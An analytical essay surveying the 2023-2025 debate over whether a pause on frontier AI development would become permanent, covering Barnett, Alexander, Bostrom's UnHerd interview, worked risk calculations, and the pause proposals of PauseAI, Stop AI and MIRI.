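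People lifted halts when they objected to a hazard that rules could manage. At Asilomar, scientists matched each experiment's containment to its estimated danger, and laboratories could build the facilities they needed. No such rules would satisfy someone who thinks cloning a person is wrong in itself. Cloning also has serious safety problems, but solving them would not remove the moral objection.

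Organised groups also wanted those halts to end. Biologists wanted to go back to their experiments, and a company wanted to sell its tests, but hardly anyone had much to gain from cloning people. The German power companies, however, lost a lot of money and sued for compensation, so strong commercial interest does not guarantee that a halt will end.

Lasting bans have also tended to leave people with another way to get most of what they wanted. Governments could test bombs underground, Germany could get electricity from other sources, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have embryos screened instead. AGI has no obvious substitute, although existing AI systems and narrower tools might satisfy many users.

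On commercial interest, AI resembles the cases in which people lifted the halt. Colbourn argued in the comments that a taboo could stop AGI without a police state, and asked how many human clones had ever been born. Barnett gave several reasons why AGI was different:

- Well-funded companies are already trying hard to build it.
- It could eventually be much cheaper to train than a human would be to clone, and easy to copy afterwards.
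- It pays off sooner, and probably far more.
- It runs on chips that people also use for video games.
- Few people feel disgust at software such as GPT-4.

These are good reasons to doubt a lasting taboo, but they also weaken his own forecast, because each would make people want to end a halt. He could answer that an unpopular ban might still last ten years, which is long enough for his 10% to 50% estimate.

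In the hazard it poses, AI looks more like the cases where a halt lasted. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 did not have to worry that a bacterium would deceive inspectors, and they could at least write down what safe handling would involve. Barnett's argument about proof therefore supports his forecast better than his historical examples do. He gave only a handful of examples, all chosen to illustrate a point, so they can't show what share of temporary halts become permanent. A lifted halt may also return, as when the White House ordered a new pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025.

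### Would anyone accept tyranny to keep a pause?

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, a research group, argued in the same debate that even if an indefinite pause required global totalitarianism, states and people would almost certainly give up the pause first. He found it hard to imagine Western countries consenting to the surveillance in Bostrom's vignette or being conquered by states that wanted it. He therefore thought pushing for a pause would raise the risk of tyranny only slightly.

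Barnett was baffled that anyone could call totalitarianism extremely unlikely. About 26% of the world's population lives under closed autocracies, he wrote, and totalitarian states were enormously influential in the twentieth century. Governments have also grown for two centuries, and Bostrom had pointed to a long trend towards larger political units. But Barnett's examples are of tyranny within individual states, and they don't suggest that the United States, China and Russia would submit to a common authority to keep AI banned.

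If Stein-Perlman is right, a ban that only a world tyranny could enforce would not become permanent, because states would end it first. A pause would then also provide only limited protection if alignment takes a very long time.

Stein-Perlman also replied that a pause doesn't have to be indefinite to be good, and that most of the benefit of pushing the world towards a pause would come in ways that did not make an indefinite one more likely. Barnett largely accepted this. He had said in the essay that he was uncertain about brief pauses and was arguing mainly against an indefinite one.

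They still disagreed about whether to campaign for an indefinite pause. Stein-Perlman said it was the wrong goal, but that advocating it was good on balance. Barnett answered that people should be very suspicious of any argument that something is bad but worth advocating. Stein-Perlman replied that he had not called an indefinite pause bad, and that whether it was bad depended on the definition, but he maintained that advocating a bad thing could sometimes be good. Campaigners often ask for more than they expect to get, but if they ask for an indefinite pause expecting governments to grant less, they could misjudge and end up with one.

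Another commenter put the chance of a worldwide pause below 1%, and said it was really zero. He named ten countries or blocs that could build AGI and gave each a 20% chance of agreeing to stop. If their decisions were independent, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A different reader replied that the decisions would not be independent, because all governments would see the same evidence about whether people could control AI. The first commenter answered that public opinion differs between countries, and that the reward for breaking the agreement grows as more countries join it. His argument is strong against a complete global halt but weaker against a halt in the few leading countries, which could delay AGI by more than ten years if the rest are far enough behind.

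### The other participants

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He found that even though everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, they disagreed about what a pause was. He sorted the proposals into five types, which differ in how the halt would end:

| Proposal | Supporters in the debate | How the halt would end |
|---|---|---|
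| Simple pause of about six months | None | On a set date |
| Surgical pause, just before AI becomes dangerous | An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab | When rivals are about to catch up |
| Regulatory pause | David Manheim, Thomas Larsen | When a regulator is ready to judge systems one by one |
| Total stop | Rob Bensinger, Holly Elmore | When alignment is solved, or when cheap hardware makes enforcement impossible |
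| No pause | Nora Belrose | Does not apply |

Alexander said the Future of Life Institute's letter was so diluted by compromise that nobody really supported what it asked for, even though thousands had signed it. Nearly everyone in the debate who favored a halt wanted it to depend on conditions, which might never be met.

A surgical pause is the least likely to become permanent. Leading labs would stop just before they could build dangerous AI, then do safety research until they had used up their lead over competitors. Alexander suggested, only half seriously, that if China were two years behind, the pause should last 1.9999 years. The threat of losing the race would force an end to the pause. But the labs would have to know when AI was about to become dangerous and how far ahead they were.

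A regulatory pause might formally end while its restrictions continued. Manheim, who wrote the essay that opened the debate, told Barnett that he wanted restrictions to continue forever on any system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe". He said that this would allow safe systems, and compared it to banning nuclear explosions while letting laboratories study nuclear power. Barnett said he was happy to keep good regulations permanently, but that a moratorium meant not building the technology at all. If Barnett was right that it would be decades or centuries before anyone could prove a system safe, Manheim's rule would have the same effect as a ban.

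Alexander expected regulators to be overcautious, and thought this might be worth it if AI could destroy the world. He cited American nuclear regulators, who he said had prevented major accidents by stopping new plants from being built between 1975 and 2023. This was exaggerated, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and dozens of plants already under construction opened after 1975. A reader of Barnett's essay doubted that regulation was the main reason for the lack of new reactors, and blamed cost overruns from badly managed, one-off construction projects. Barnett conceded that he knew little about the question.

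Belrose opposed all of these pauses. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she wrote that the world was unlikely to establish a global pause that worked, and that enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny, which she counted as an existential risk. In a list of other predictions that Alexander quoted, she expected the question of when to lift the pause to become a culture war almost unrelated to the state of safety research. That supports Barnett's view that a pause would be hard to end. But she also expected political pressure to end it as other countries caught up, which suggests the opposite.

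After the debate, Manheim said Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He did not accept that a policy would last indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. He also concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, and that pessimists about alignment were generally open to evidence that particular systems were safe. That may be true of the people in this debate, but Barnett was also worried about people with other reasons to keep AI banned.

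### A permanent halt without a police state

Alexander thought it was silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work, and that ordinary voters would turn against an AI ban when it affected their laptops. A forecasting tool he used predicted that transformative AI would arrive in 2040, and even the strictest limits on computing he could enter delayed it only to 2070.

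He was still uneasy, because he thought humanity's prospects without AI were poor. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. If nobody built AI, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that within a hundred years humanity would be dead, most likely from engineered pathogens, or in severe economic and political decline. He didn't think these figures ruled out a pause, because a short, well-designed one could make AI a lot safer without adding much to the other risks. By the calculation based on *Astronomical Waste*, he should accept a pause that could halve the 20% risk only if the chance of its becoming permanent was below about 11%.

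Alexander then suggested how a halt might last without tyranny. He wrote that people a hundred years ago would have been surprised to learn that California would effectively ban building houses, and would have said it took a hypercompetent police state. In fact, California did so by making construction slow and annoying.

Barnett replied by email that when the Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, people were already worried that it could lead to something like a housing ban. He also thought the comparison failed because a housing ban can have exceptions. If California makes building difficult, people can build in Texas, and California's policy still works in California. A ban on AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train the same system in Switzerland.

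Alexander answered that by his own reasoning such rules could not stop AI for decades, but that governments so often ban things without really trying that he had to say "maybe". Rules might slow progress in hardware and algorithms so much that civilisation loses the ability to advance before anyone can build AI on a laptop. He thought this more likely than a global police state. This scenario doesn't require anyone to intend a permanent ban or enforce one for centuries. But progress in hardware and algorithms would have to slow almost everywhere, so Barnett's objection about Switzerland still partly applies.

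### Pause advocates who accepted that it might never end

On 23 September, in a comment on Larsen's essay, Colbourn wrote that he did not think anyone was still seriously proposing a pause with a fixed end. By "pause" he meant a global, indefinite halt to frontier AI development until the world agreed on a solution to the existential risks from AI, including alignment, deliberate misuse, and coordination among many AI systems. He accepted that the pause would become "effectively permanent" if this proved impossible. He repeated the demand on 12 October in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (2023), arguing that opponents of a halt thought either that superhuman AI was far off or that it was unlikely to kill everyone.

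Barnett did not expect complete agreement on AI safety until perhaps long after companies had deployed the technology. If he was right, Colbourn's condition would lead to a permanent ban. Colbourn could relax this condition by accepting less than a full consensus. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he suggested instead requiring only full solutions to alignment, interpretability and attempts to get around safeguards for the most advanced models that existed when the pause began.

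Colbourn did not regard a permanent pause as the loss of humanity's future. He wrote in a footnote that people could still have a good future with "all the nice things", and that it "might just take a bit longer". Bostrom believes the opposite, and Colbourn did not say how people would get there without superintelligence. Gerald Monroe, who argued against a pause in the comments on Barnett's essay, guessed that a world without ageing and death might be 50 to 100 years away with superintelligence and more than a thousand years away without it. He could not check this either, but if he was roughly right, Colbourn's "bit longer" would exceed the lifetime of everyone now alive.

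Holly Elmore, who was leading protests against AI companies, told Alexander by email that he had paid too little attention to the possibility that nobody would ever solve alignment. She said most people campaigning for a pause wanted a long one, to give researchers time to solve alignment or governments time to put effective regulations in place. If alignment turned out to be impossible, she said, people would at least not die.

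## November 2023: Nick Bostrom warns of a permanent ban, and pause advocates reply

Colbourn and Elmore could accept a pause that never ended, because people would survive it. Nick Bostrom thought a permanent pause would be a tragedy. In November 2023 he told Florence Read of UnHerd, a British online magazine, that society might become too frightened ever to build advanced AI. Matthew Barnett had made a similar argument two months earlier, but he opposed a long pause. Bostrom had spent two decades explaining why AI was dangerous, so some people took his warning to mean he had changed sides.

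UnHerd published the conversation as a video, *How AI will lead to tyranny* (2023), on 10 November. An edited text followed on 12 November, according to *Nick Things*, a newsletter item from The Browser. The text omits several of the most disputed remarks, which are in a transcript of the last part of the video. Jordan Chase-Young posted the transcript on Twitter, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in his post *Bostrom Goes Unheard*.

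### What Bostrom told Read

Mowshowitz estimated that the first 80% of the video interview dealt almost entirely with existential risk. Bostrom said that no obvious barrier would keep AI from surpassing human control within a year or two, though he did not think this was the most likely outcome. He said researchers needed a way to steer AI that would still work once it was smarter than they were, and that they might have to get it right on the first try.

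Read then asked about the best case. Bostrom answered that the benefits were enormous and that never developing advanced AI would be tragic. Over the previous year he had begun to worry that society might overshoot and reach "a permafrost", in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. He still thought this unlikely, but less unlikely than a year before, and he gave no probability.

Bostrom said that AI was more dangerous than most people had realised, and that the best level of concern was slightly higher than the current one. He wanted concern to rise to that level and no further.

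| Remark | Edited text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Never developing advanced AI would be tragic | Yes | Yes |
| A "permafrost" is unlikely, but less so than a year ago | Yes | Yes |
| Concern should be slightly higher than it is | Yes | Yes |
| People move in herds, and stigma could silence anyone who defends AI | Yes | Yes |
| AI should come before a radical biotechnology revolution | Yes | Yes |
| Public concern is like a "wrecking ball" | No | Yes |
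| A few more years of similar change in attitudes would bring a ban | No | Yes |
| Surveillance, propaganda and censorship could make the stigma permanent | No | Yes |
| He regrets his focus on risk | No | Yes |

The editing changed the meaning of one remark. In the text, Bostrom says that there "may pretty much be a permanent ban on AI". In the video, he asks people to plot how far the attitudes of the public and policymakers had moved in the past year. If they moved as far in each of the next three years, he says, the result would be more or less a permanent ban.

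One year is a short period from which to draw a trend. Bostrom's examples were a British summit on AI safety and a White House executive order, which both fell far short of a ban and did not stop anyone from training a model. Attitudes also did not keep moving in one direction, at least in the press. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a recap of the year by a critic of AI alarm, described a panic that had "reached a peak and then fell down". That is one critic's impression of news coverage and does not measure public opinion, but it is a reason to be wary of extrapolating from 2023.

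### From a stampede to a permanent ban

Bostrom feared a backlash against AI because nobody could steer it precisely. He said that people get an idea and move in herds, so criticism of AI might become an uncontrolled social stampede. AI could end up so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it. Geoffrey Miller had predicted much the same in May, but he hoped the stigma would delay AGI for a few decades, while Bostrom feared it would be permanent.

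His reason, which he gave only in the video, was that a ban on more advanced AI would leave existing AI in use. Governments could apply it to surveillance, propaganda and censorship, and whatever was orthodox five or ten years later might get "locked in somehow", so that humanity would never take the next step.

Earlier in the interview, he had said that governments had long been able to collect phone calls and social media posts but needed human analysts to read them. AI could analyse everybody's political opinions at once and write a different persuasive message for each person. A government that combined this with facial recognition and credit card records would have a good idea of what each citizen was doing and thinking, and might make itself impossible to overthrow.

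Barnett thinks keeping AI banned for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. If Bostrom is right about the tools, such a state would be much cheaper to run than those of the twentieth century, and a halt to frontier development would not take the tools away. But a government can lock in an orthodoxy only where it rules, so a permanent ban would require every country able to build AGI to lock in the same one. Bostrom did not explain how that would happen. Rulers who owed their power to AI would also be tempted to exempt themselves from the ban and build better AI.

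Mowshowitz doubted that societies lock themselves into anything for so long, and he was also sceptical of similar arguments by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. One of his readers noted how many social changes had happened in the past hundred years, and saw little reason to think that people would stay stuck without AGI. If society went too far, the reader wrote, it would have a thousand years to correct the mistake, whereas nobody could correct a failure of alignment that killed everyone. This is a good reply to the fear of stigma alone, but it is weaker against Bostrom's full scenario, because past attitudes changed under governments that could not monitor everyone's opinions.

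Mowshowitz also complained that he kept hearing two incompatible objections to caution. Some people told him nobody could stop AI, so any attempt would only slow it and make things worse. Others said society could stop AI rather easily and was in danger of doing so. He thought some people switched between the two as it suited them. Bostrom did not switch, since he consistently called a permanent halt unlikely.

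### Did Bostrom recant?

Chase-Young introduced his transcript with the word "FINALLY" and announced that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to it on his blog under the line "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". Cowen was joking about the investor Peter Thiel, who, according to Mowshowitz, had several times called Bostrom the Antichrist and seemed to mean it. The writer Louis Anslow said that Bostrom had broken ranks. Marc Andreessen's whole response was "FFS". Mowshowitz enjoyed it because it was the only reaction he had seen from people who played down the danger that did not treat Bostrom as a convert.

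The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* similarly called Bostrom one of the biggest doomsayers and said he had done "an about-face". It accurately reported that he still found concern about AI too low and a ban unlikely. But it also called the risks of superintelligent AI purely theoretical and fictional, which contradicts most of what he said in the interview. It cited fears of nuclear power and genetic engineering as proof that alarm does harm. Those fears may have done a lot of harm, but people still use both technologies, so they are examples of excessive caution rather than of a permanent halt.

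Only Bostrom's remark about regret gives the word "recantation" much support. When Read asked whether he regretted his focus on risk, he began his answer with "Yeah, because", but the explanation that followed did not describe a mistake. He said that for decades about 10,000 people had been building AI while perhaps five thought about how to control it. Now that others recognised the problem, there was less need for him to add to the concern. That is a reason to do something else from 2023 onwards, but it does not suggest that he should have acted differently in 2014, when he published *Superintelligence*, the book that made his warnings famous.

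Mowshowitz was puzzled by the answer for the same reason. He concluded that Bostrom regretted talking about the dangers of AI without mentioning that society could overreact. Bostrom may instead have said "yeah" just to start his sentence. On either reading, he still thought AI was dangerous but had changed his mind about what people most needed to hear.

Mowshowitz called Chase-Young's summary highly misleading, though not quite a lie, and thanked him for posting the transcript. The summary seems to have misled people on both sides. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied to a claim Bostrom had not made, that there was a "strong chance" of overreaction. Mowshowitz attributed this to how the discussion had been framed.

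Bostrom's position is still odd, because he wanted more concern but saw less need to add to it. Mowshowitz suggested this could be because concern will rise without campaigners' help as AI becomes more capable. Concern was below the best level in November 2023, but it could therefore go past that level later, and a further push might do harm. Mowshowitz agreed that concern would rise, but he did not expect it to rise enough, especially if people stopped pushing.

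### AI before biotechnology

Bostrom gave Read a separate reason not to delay AI too long. He thought that advanced synthetic biology (the engineering of new organisms) and molecular nanotechnology (which would build things atom by atom) might also kill everyone. Humanity would have to survive all three if AI came last, but if AI came first and went well, Bostrom thought it would deal with the other two dangers.

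Bostrom had made this argument twenty years earlier in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that a superintelligence could help reduce or remove other existential risks, such as the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism. He concluded that the total risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Suppose, for illustration, that the arrival of biotechnology carries a 5% risk of extinction, nanotechnology another 5%, and AI 10%. If AI comes last, the chance of surviving all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%, so the total risk is about 19%. If AI comes first and removes the other dangers, the total risk is 10%.

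| What happens | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology, then nanotechnology, then AI | 18.8% |
| AI first, with the same care | 10% |
| AI first, in a hurry that raises its own risk to 15% | 15% |
| AI first, in a hurry that raises its own risk to 25% | 25% |
| AI first, with the same care, but it only halves each of the other risks | 14.4% |
| No AI, with the other two risks unchanged | 9.8% |

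With these figures, developing AI first is worthwhile as long as rushing adds less than about nine percentage points to its risk. Bostrom told Read that the matter was more complicated than his simple version because people need time to prepare for AI. The phrase "with great care" had served as the same qualification in 2003. The advantage of developing AI early depends on how much each extra year of preparation lowers the risk from AI, compared with how much risk other technologies pose in that year.

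The advantage of getting AI first also shrinks as AI becomes more dangerous. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, close to MIRI's estimate, and the other risks stay at 5% each. The total risk is then 91% if AI comes last and 90% if it comes first, so a delay that lowered the risk from AI by even two percentage points would be better than getting AI first. People who agree with Bostrom about the order of technologies can therefore still want to wait, if they think AI is dangerous enough and that waiting would help.

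The last row of the table is a problem for anyone who uses this argument against a permanent ban, because never building AI carries a slightly lower risk of extinction than building it first. Bostrom avoided this result in 2003 by assuming that if superintelligence was feasible, somebody would probably build it sooner or later, so humanity would have to take the gamble "no matter what". By 2023 he was worried that this assumption might be false. The order in which technologies arrive is a reason to build AI early if somebody is going to build it anyway, but it does not show that people should build it at all.

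Bostrom had two other reasons to think that never building AI would be bad. He believed that every really great future depended on superintelligence, and he doubted that civilisation would stay on track for the thousand years that a frightened public might want to wait. The risks in the table each arise once, but a world without AI might face new dangers every year. If the chance of extinction from all other causes were one in a thousand each year, the total risk would be about 5% over fifty years and 63% over a thousand. That would make a very long wait dangerous, but it matters little for a pause of a decade or two.

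Mowshowitz accepted the argument about order and said that nearly everyone he knew who worried about extinction did too. He strongly disagreed with the view, which he attributed to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that waiting might be more dangerous than going ahead. He expected that for decades he would worry more about nuclear war than about nanotechnology or synthetic biology, unless AI made those technologies more dangerous.

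He did think that AI was making them more dangerous, and that this would continue until roughly the arrival of AGI. People cannot simply choose to have AGI first, because weaker systems come before it and may help someone build a pathogen. If that added a 3% risk, the total risk with AGI first would be 12.7% instead of 10%. This is still lower than 18.8%, but it weakens the case for haste.

Two of his readers raised other objections to the argument. One said that safe measures could deal with most other existential risks, so AI should be credited only with the further reduction in risk it would bring. Space colonies, for example, would survive a pandemic or runaway nanotechnology, though they would be no defence against a hostile AI. If such measures cut the risks from biotechnology and nanotechnology to 1% each, developing AI last would give a total risk of 11.8%, and the advantage of developing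 it first would nearly disappear. The reader did not say how long self-sufficient colonies would take to build.

The other reader wanted almost every other technological revolution to come before AI, because each would be practice for a stranger one. The more dangerous AI is, the less that practice would have to help. If AI's risk is 10% when it comes first, going through the other two revolutions beforehand would have to reduce it to about 0.3% to be worthwhile. If the risk is 50%, a reduction to about 45% would be enough.

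### Replies from people who feared AI more

Bensinger said that people who worried about extinction did not want humanity to give up AGI forever, and that anyone who thought they did had not been paying attention. He agreed that society could overreact, but believed underreaction was "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly".

Bensinger, speaking for MIRI's leaders in 2022, had said that never building superintelligence, the result of a permanent ban, would be the worst catastrophe in history. He still thought underreaction was worse on average than overreaction, because most overreactions would not be permanent. He saw two catastrophic outcomes, a rush to superintelligence that destroys humanity and a future in which nobody ever builds it. Between them were many futures in which society is too cautious and takes far too long, which he thought would be moderately bad. When people asked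 him to describe a realistic future in which humanity survives, he usually included an overreaction of this sort, because realistic futures contain mistakes.

To understand the disagreement, Bensinger asked whether Bostrom thought that governments could easily regulate hardware and software, or that superintelligence was not very dangerous. But he conceded part of Bostrom's point about the wrecking ball. He said that asking policymakers and the public to respond sensibly to a fast-changing technical field was a last resort, and that nobody could easily predict or steer what came next. He was glad that people who feared AI were willing to voice worries like Bostrom's in public, because this made it possible to change strategy if the worries proved right.

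Mowshowitz guessed that the chance of nobody ever building AGI was more than 1%. He also guessed that it was less than 10%, provided that AGI is not too difficult technically and that civilisation does not destroy itself for at least a few decades. He did not derive these figures from anything. Barnett's much higher range of 10% to 50% was for a long delay, not for AGI never being built.

Mowshowitz would rather AGI never be built than face a very high chance that everyone would soon be dead. He called never building it tragic, but far less tragic than extinction. He would accept some risk to have AGI, up to a limit above 2% but far below both 50% and his estimate of the actual risk.

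Zvi Mowshowitz thought that how much concern about AI society needs depends on how well it uses that concern. In his view, well-aimed rules achieve more for a given amount of fear, and they also make AI safer, which leaves less to be afraid of. If governments respond clumsily, the public has to be much more frightened before those governments do enough of the right things. He therefore told people who wanted less alarm to help him work out responses that might succeed. He saw this as a way out of a problem he had raised in "The Dial of Progress", where he worried that public debate could only choose between more caution and less.

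He was not confident that a middle path would work. It would have to stop people from building dangerous systems until they knew how to do so safely, while still letting them use ordinary AI and not ruling out AGI for good. He could not describe how the world would get there, and he pointed out that nobody yet knew how to stop AI even bluntly. If there were no middle path, he would choose never to build AGI. One reader thought this was by far the most likely case and said that a risk well below 50% would justify smashing all the microchips.

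Bostrom wanted society to stop at the right level of concern. Mowshowitz and Bensinger did not expect society to get this exactly right, and they preferred too much caution to too little. Mowshowitz argued that if nobody accuses you of overreacting to a possible catastrophe, you are probably doing too little. In most futures in which he was still alive and writing, he expected to be complaining that many restrictions on AI had gone too far. Erring toward caution is reasonable if people can later repeal bad restrictions, but Bostrom doubted that they could.

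Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, expected society to do too much and too little at once, taking dramatic actions that would not help much while failing to take simple ones that would help a lot more. He cited recent history but gave no specifics. He said that talk of under- and overreaction puts all the possible responses on one scale and leaves out most of what matters. The companies would see the badly aimed backlash that one of Miller's readers had predicted as an overreaction, Miles would see it as an underreaction, and both would be right.

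### When more alarm is worth it

Bostrom talked about thinking "on the margin", and his idea of an optimal level of concern implies a test for each further bit of alarm. More alarm is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance that nobody ever builds AGI, after weighting each by how bad it is. Let E be the fall in the chance of extinction and N the rise in the chance of never. Let w be how bad never is compared with extinction, so that w = 1 if the two are equally bad and w = 0.5 if never is half as bad. More alarm is worthwhile if

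E > w × N.

At low levels of concern, a little more might greatly lower the chance of extinction and hardly affect the chance of a permanent ban. As concern grows, the gains probably shrink and the danger of a permanent ban rises. The optimal level is where E has fallen to w × N, and any concern beyond it is overshoot.

In October, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) had set out a principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that explains why both outcomes belong in the test. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price was criticizing well-qualified commentators who neglected this principle when discussing AI, but it also applies to a permanent ban. If never building AGI would be nearly as bad as extinction, a 1% chance, the bottom of Mowshowitz's range, is too high to ignore.

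Mowshowitz's choice between never building AGI and risking extinction gives a rough value for w. If someone is indifferent between a world that certainly never builds AGI and a gamble that ends in extinction with probability r and otherwise goes well, they must consider never building it r times as bad as extinction. Mowshowitz put his limit above 2% and far below 50%, so his w is above 0.02 and far below 0.5. The calculation from *Astronomical Waste* gives a w of about 1, because it treats extinction and a permanent ban as equally bad. Someone who accepted it completely would prefer a 99% risk of extinction to a ban that was certain to be permanent, which few people would.

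An estimate of w, how bad a permanent ban would be relative to extinction, should also account for what might happen during the ban. Bostrom warned that humanity could go extinct by other means, perhaps synthetic biology, without "ever getting at least to roll the die" with AI. If half of all worlds without AGI ended in extinction and the other half were a fifth as bad as extinction, w would be 0.6.

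Some invented examples show how the test works:

| Action | Fall in the chance of extinction | Rise in the chance of never | Worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign that leads to limits on the largest training runs | 2 points | 1 point | Yes, even if never is as bad as extinction |
| A campaign that makes people hate all AI | 0.5 points | 2 points | Only if never is less than a quarter as bad |
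| A ban on popular AI products that leaves frontier training alone | None | 0.5 points | No |
| Safety tests that few people notice | 1 point | None | Yes |

Bensinger's reply does not settle the matter by itself, because he compared the total chances of the two errors, while the test depends on how much further alarm would change them. Someone who sees a 90% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of never building advanced AI should still reject a campaign that raises the chance of never building it without lowering the chance of extinction. But a high risk of extinction leaves more to gain from alarm, and a small chance of never building advanced AI limits the harm alarm can do. If Mowshowitz's upper figure of 10% for that chance already includes the effect of all the alarm he expects, then alarm adds at most ten points to it. The alarm would be worthwhile for anyone if it lowered the chance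 of extinction by more than that.

This test fits Mowshowitz's own explanation of the dispute, which was that he and Bensinger differed from Bostrom mainly over how hard it would be to stop AI. If it is very hard, modest concern will achieve little, and even great concern is unlikely to produce a permanent ban. Bensinger also thought that AGI built soon would probably kill everyone, which makes each effective precaution more valuable. Bostrom was more willing to believe that an overreaction would last, which raises N, and was probably more worried about other disasters in the meantime, which raises w. These differences could lead them to give opposite advice even if they had the same values.

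Nobody in the exchange estimated E or N. N is especially hard to judge because it depends on whether people can direct public alarm at particular risks. Mowshowitz thought they could. He argued that without Bostrom, there would be less concern about extinction but not proportionally less about AI's everyday harms. This counts against the dial analogy, but the evidence comes from years when mostly specialists paid attention, and a mass movement might be harder to direct.

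One of his readers thought that almost all public advocacy did harm because it would turn AI into a partisan issue, with the left trying to regulate bias and the right trying to build AI faster than China. The reader preferred quiet agreements between the parties. Another expected the split to go the other way. A Fox News reporter had asked the White House about Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down, and a Republican senator, John Kennedy, had raised extinction at a hearing in May. Quiet agreements could lower the chance of extinction without creating a stigma, but they might not produce anything as drastic as the halt Bensinger wanted.

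## 2024 and 2025: how those who want a halt say it should end

In 2023, people who feared a permanent ban on AI often had to guess what would persuade campaigners to end one. Over the next two years, groups that want a halt published more detailed proposals, with governing bodies, limits on computing and sometimes conditions for starting again. Several would cap the computation used to train a model. The proposals differ much more on who could lift the cap and on what evidence.

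### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI and Stop AI both campaign against the race to build AGI, but only Stop AI asks for a permanent ban.

In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked governments to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, or was expected to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI wants all UN member states to sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would approve large training runs and decide which models companies could release. The pause would not affect narrow systems, such as those that detect cancer in images.

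PauseAI therefore states a condition for ending the pause and names an agency to apply it, but the condition is strict. The agency could allow more powerful systems only if their safety "can be guaranteed". This requirement is open to Matthew Barnett's objection that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. The systems would also have to be under strong democratic control. PauseAI says that the alignment problem may be unsolvable and that, if so, governments should never allow anyone to train such systems.

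By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) was calling its proposal a "temporary pause". Its *Mitigating pause failures* says that nobody should press "play" while people still don't know how to build safe AI. Calling the pause temporary doesn't limit how long it would last, because it would continue until people met that condition.

To prevent a compute overhang, PauseAI would also pause relevant improvements in hardware. Its 2024 proposal suggested that governments consider limiting both the publication of more efficient training algorithms and advances in chip design and quantum computing. This would make a pause safer to end, but it would also stop a lot of other technology. Scott Alexander had imagined a permanent halt happening this way.

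Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban AI that is smarter than humans. It mainly argues that no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever, so nobody should ever build one. It also wants governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4. It proposes a new US agency whose members have expert knowledge of AI, do not profit from it, and believe that controlling AGI is impossible. It says officials without this belief would fail to enforce a permanent ban. Under this rule, an official persuaded by evidence that AGI could be controlled would no longer be qualified to serve.

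No experiment can show that a bridge or a vaccine will stay safe forever either. Stop AI's argument also depends on the claim that one failure of AGI would kill everyone and leave nobody to correct the mistake. Someone who believes this has good reason to demand far stronger evidence than people demand for a bridge. But it does not follow that the risk must be zero, especially if, as Nick Bostrom thinks, humanity would face other deadly dangers without AGI. Stop AI dismisses the benefits of AGI, such as a cure for cancer, because nobody can prove AGI safe, but it does not consider what might kill people during a permanent ban.

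Stop AI says it does not necessarily want to ban all AI, but its proposed limits are hard to reconcile with this. It would begin with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, which it says is roughly what GPT-4's training took, and then lower the cap to 10¹². MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its November 2025 draft of an international agreement gives limits between those two figures. The table shows how long one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, would take to reach each limit at its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

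| Limit on training | Proposal | Time for one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Ceiling in PauseAI's proposal and first step in Stop AI's | 320 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI would ban all training above this | 32 years |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI would ban further training of an existing model above this | 3 years |
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI would monitor training above this | 4 months |
| 10¹² FLOP | Final ceiling in Stop AI's proposal | A thousandth of a second |

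Stop AI compared its final ceiling to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The group may have confused the total number of operations used in training with the number a computer performs each second. Taken literally, the ceiling would outlaw nearly every neural network now in use.

### MIRI's plan to make people smarter first

MIRI's slogan is "Shut it Down", but in a footnote in its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it still wanted humanity to build smarter-than-human AI one day, after people had learned how to make it safe. Until governments are ready to shut AI down, MIRI asks them to prepare an "off-switch", the laws and technical controls that would let them halt dangerous development quickly.

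In its strategy update that January, MIRI had set two conditions for ending a halt. Humanity's understanding had to have "drastically changed", with good reason for confidence in it, and people had to be able to keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. MIRI wrote in its newsletter that it expected this to take "a very long time". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda in line with MIRI's position, says it could take decades of dedicated research.

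MIRI admitted in a footnote that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to go ahead. A commenter on the update worried that the next few years might bring either real progress in alignment or fake progress that most people could not tell from it. The commenter feared that regulators might trust the fake progress, which could get everyone killed, or come to distrust all progress, in which case the halt would never end.

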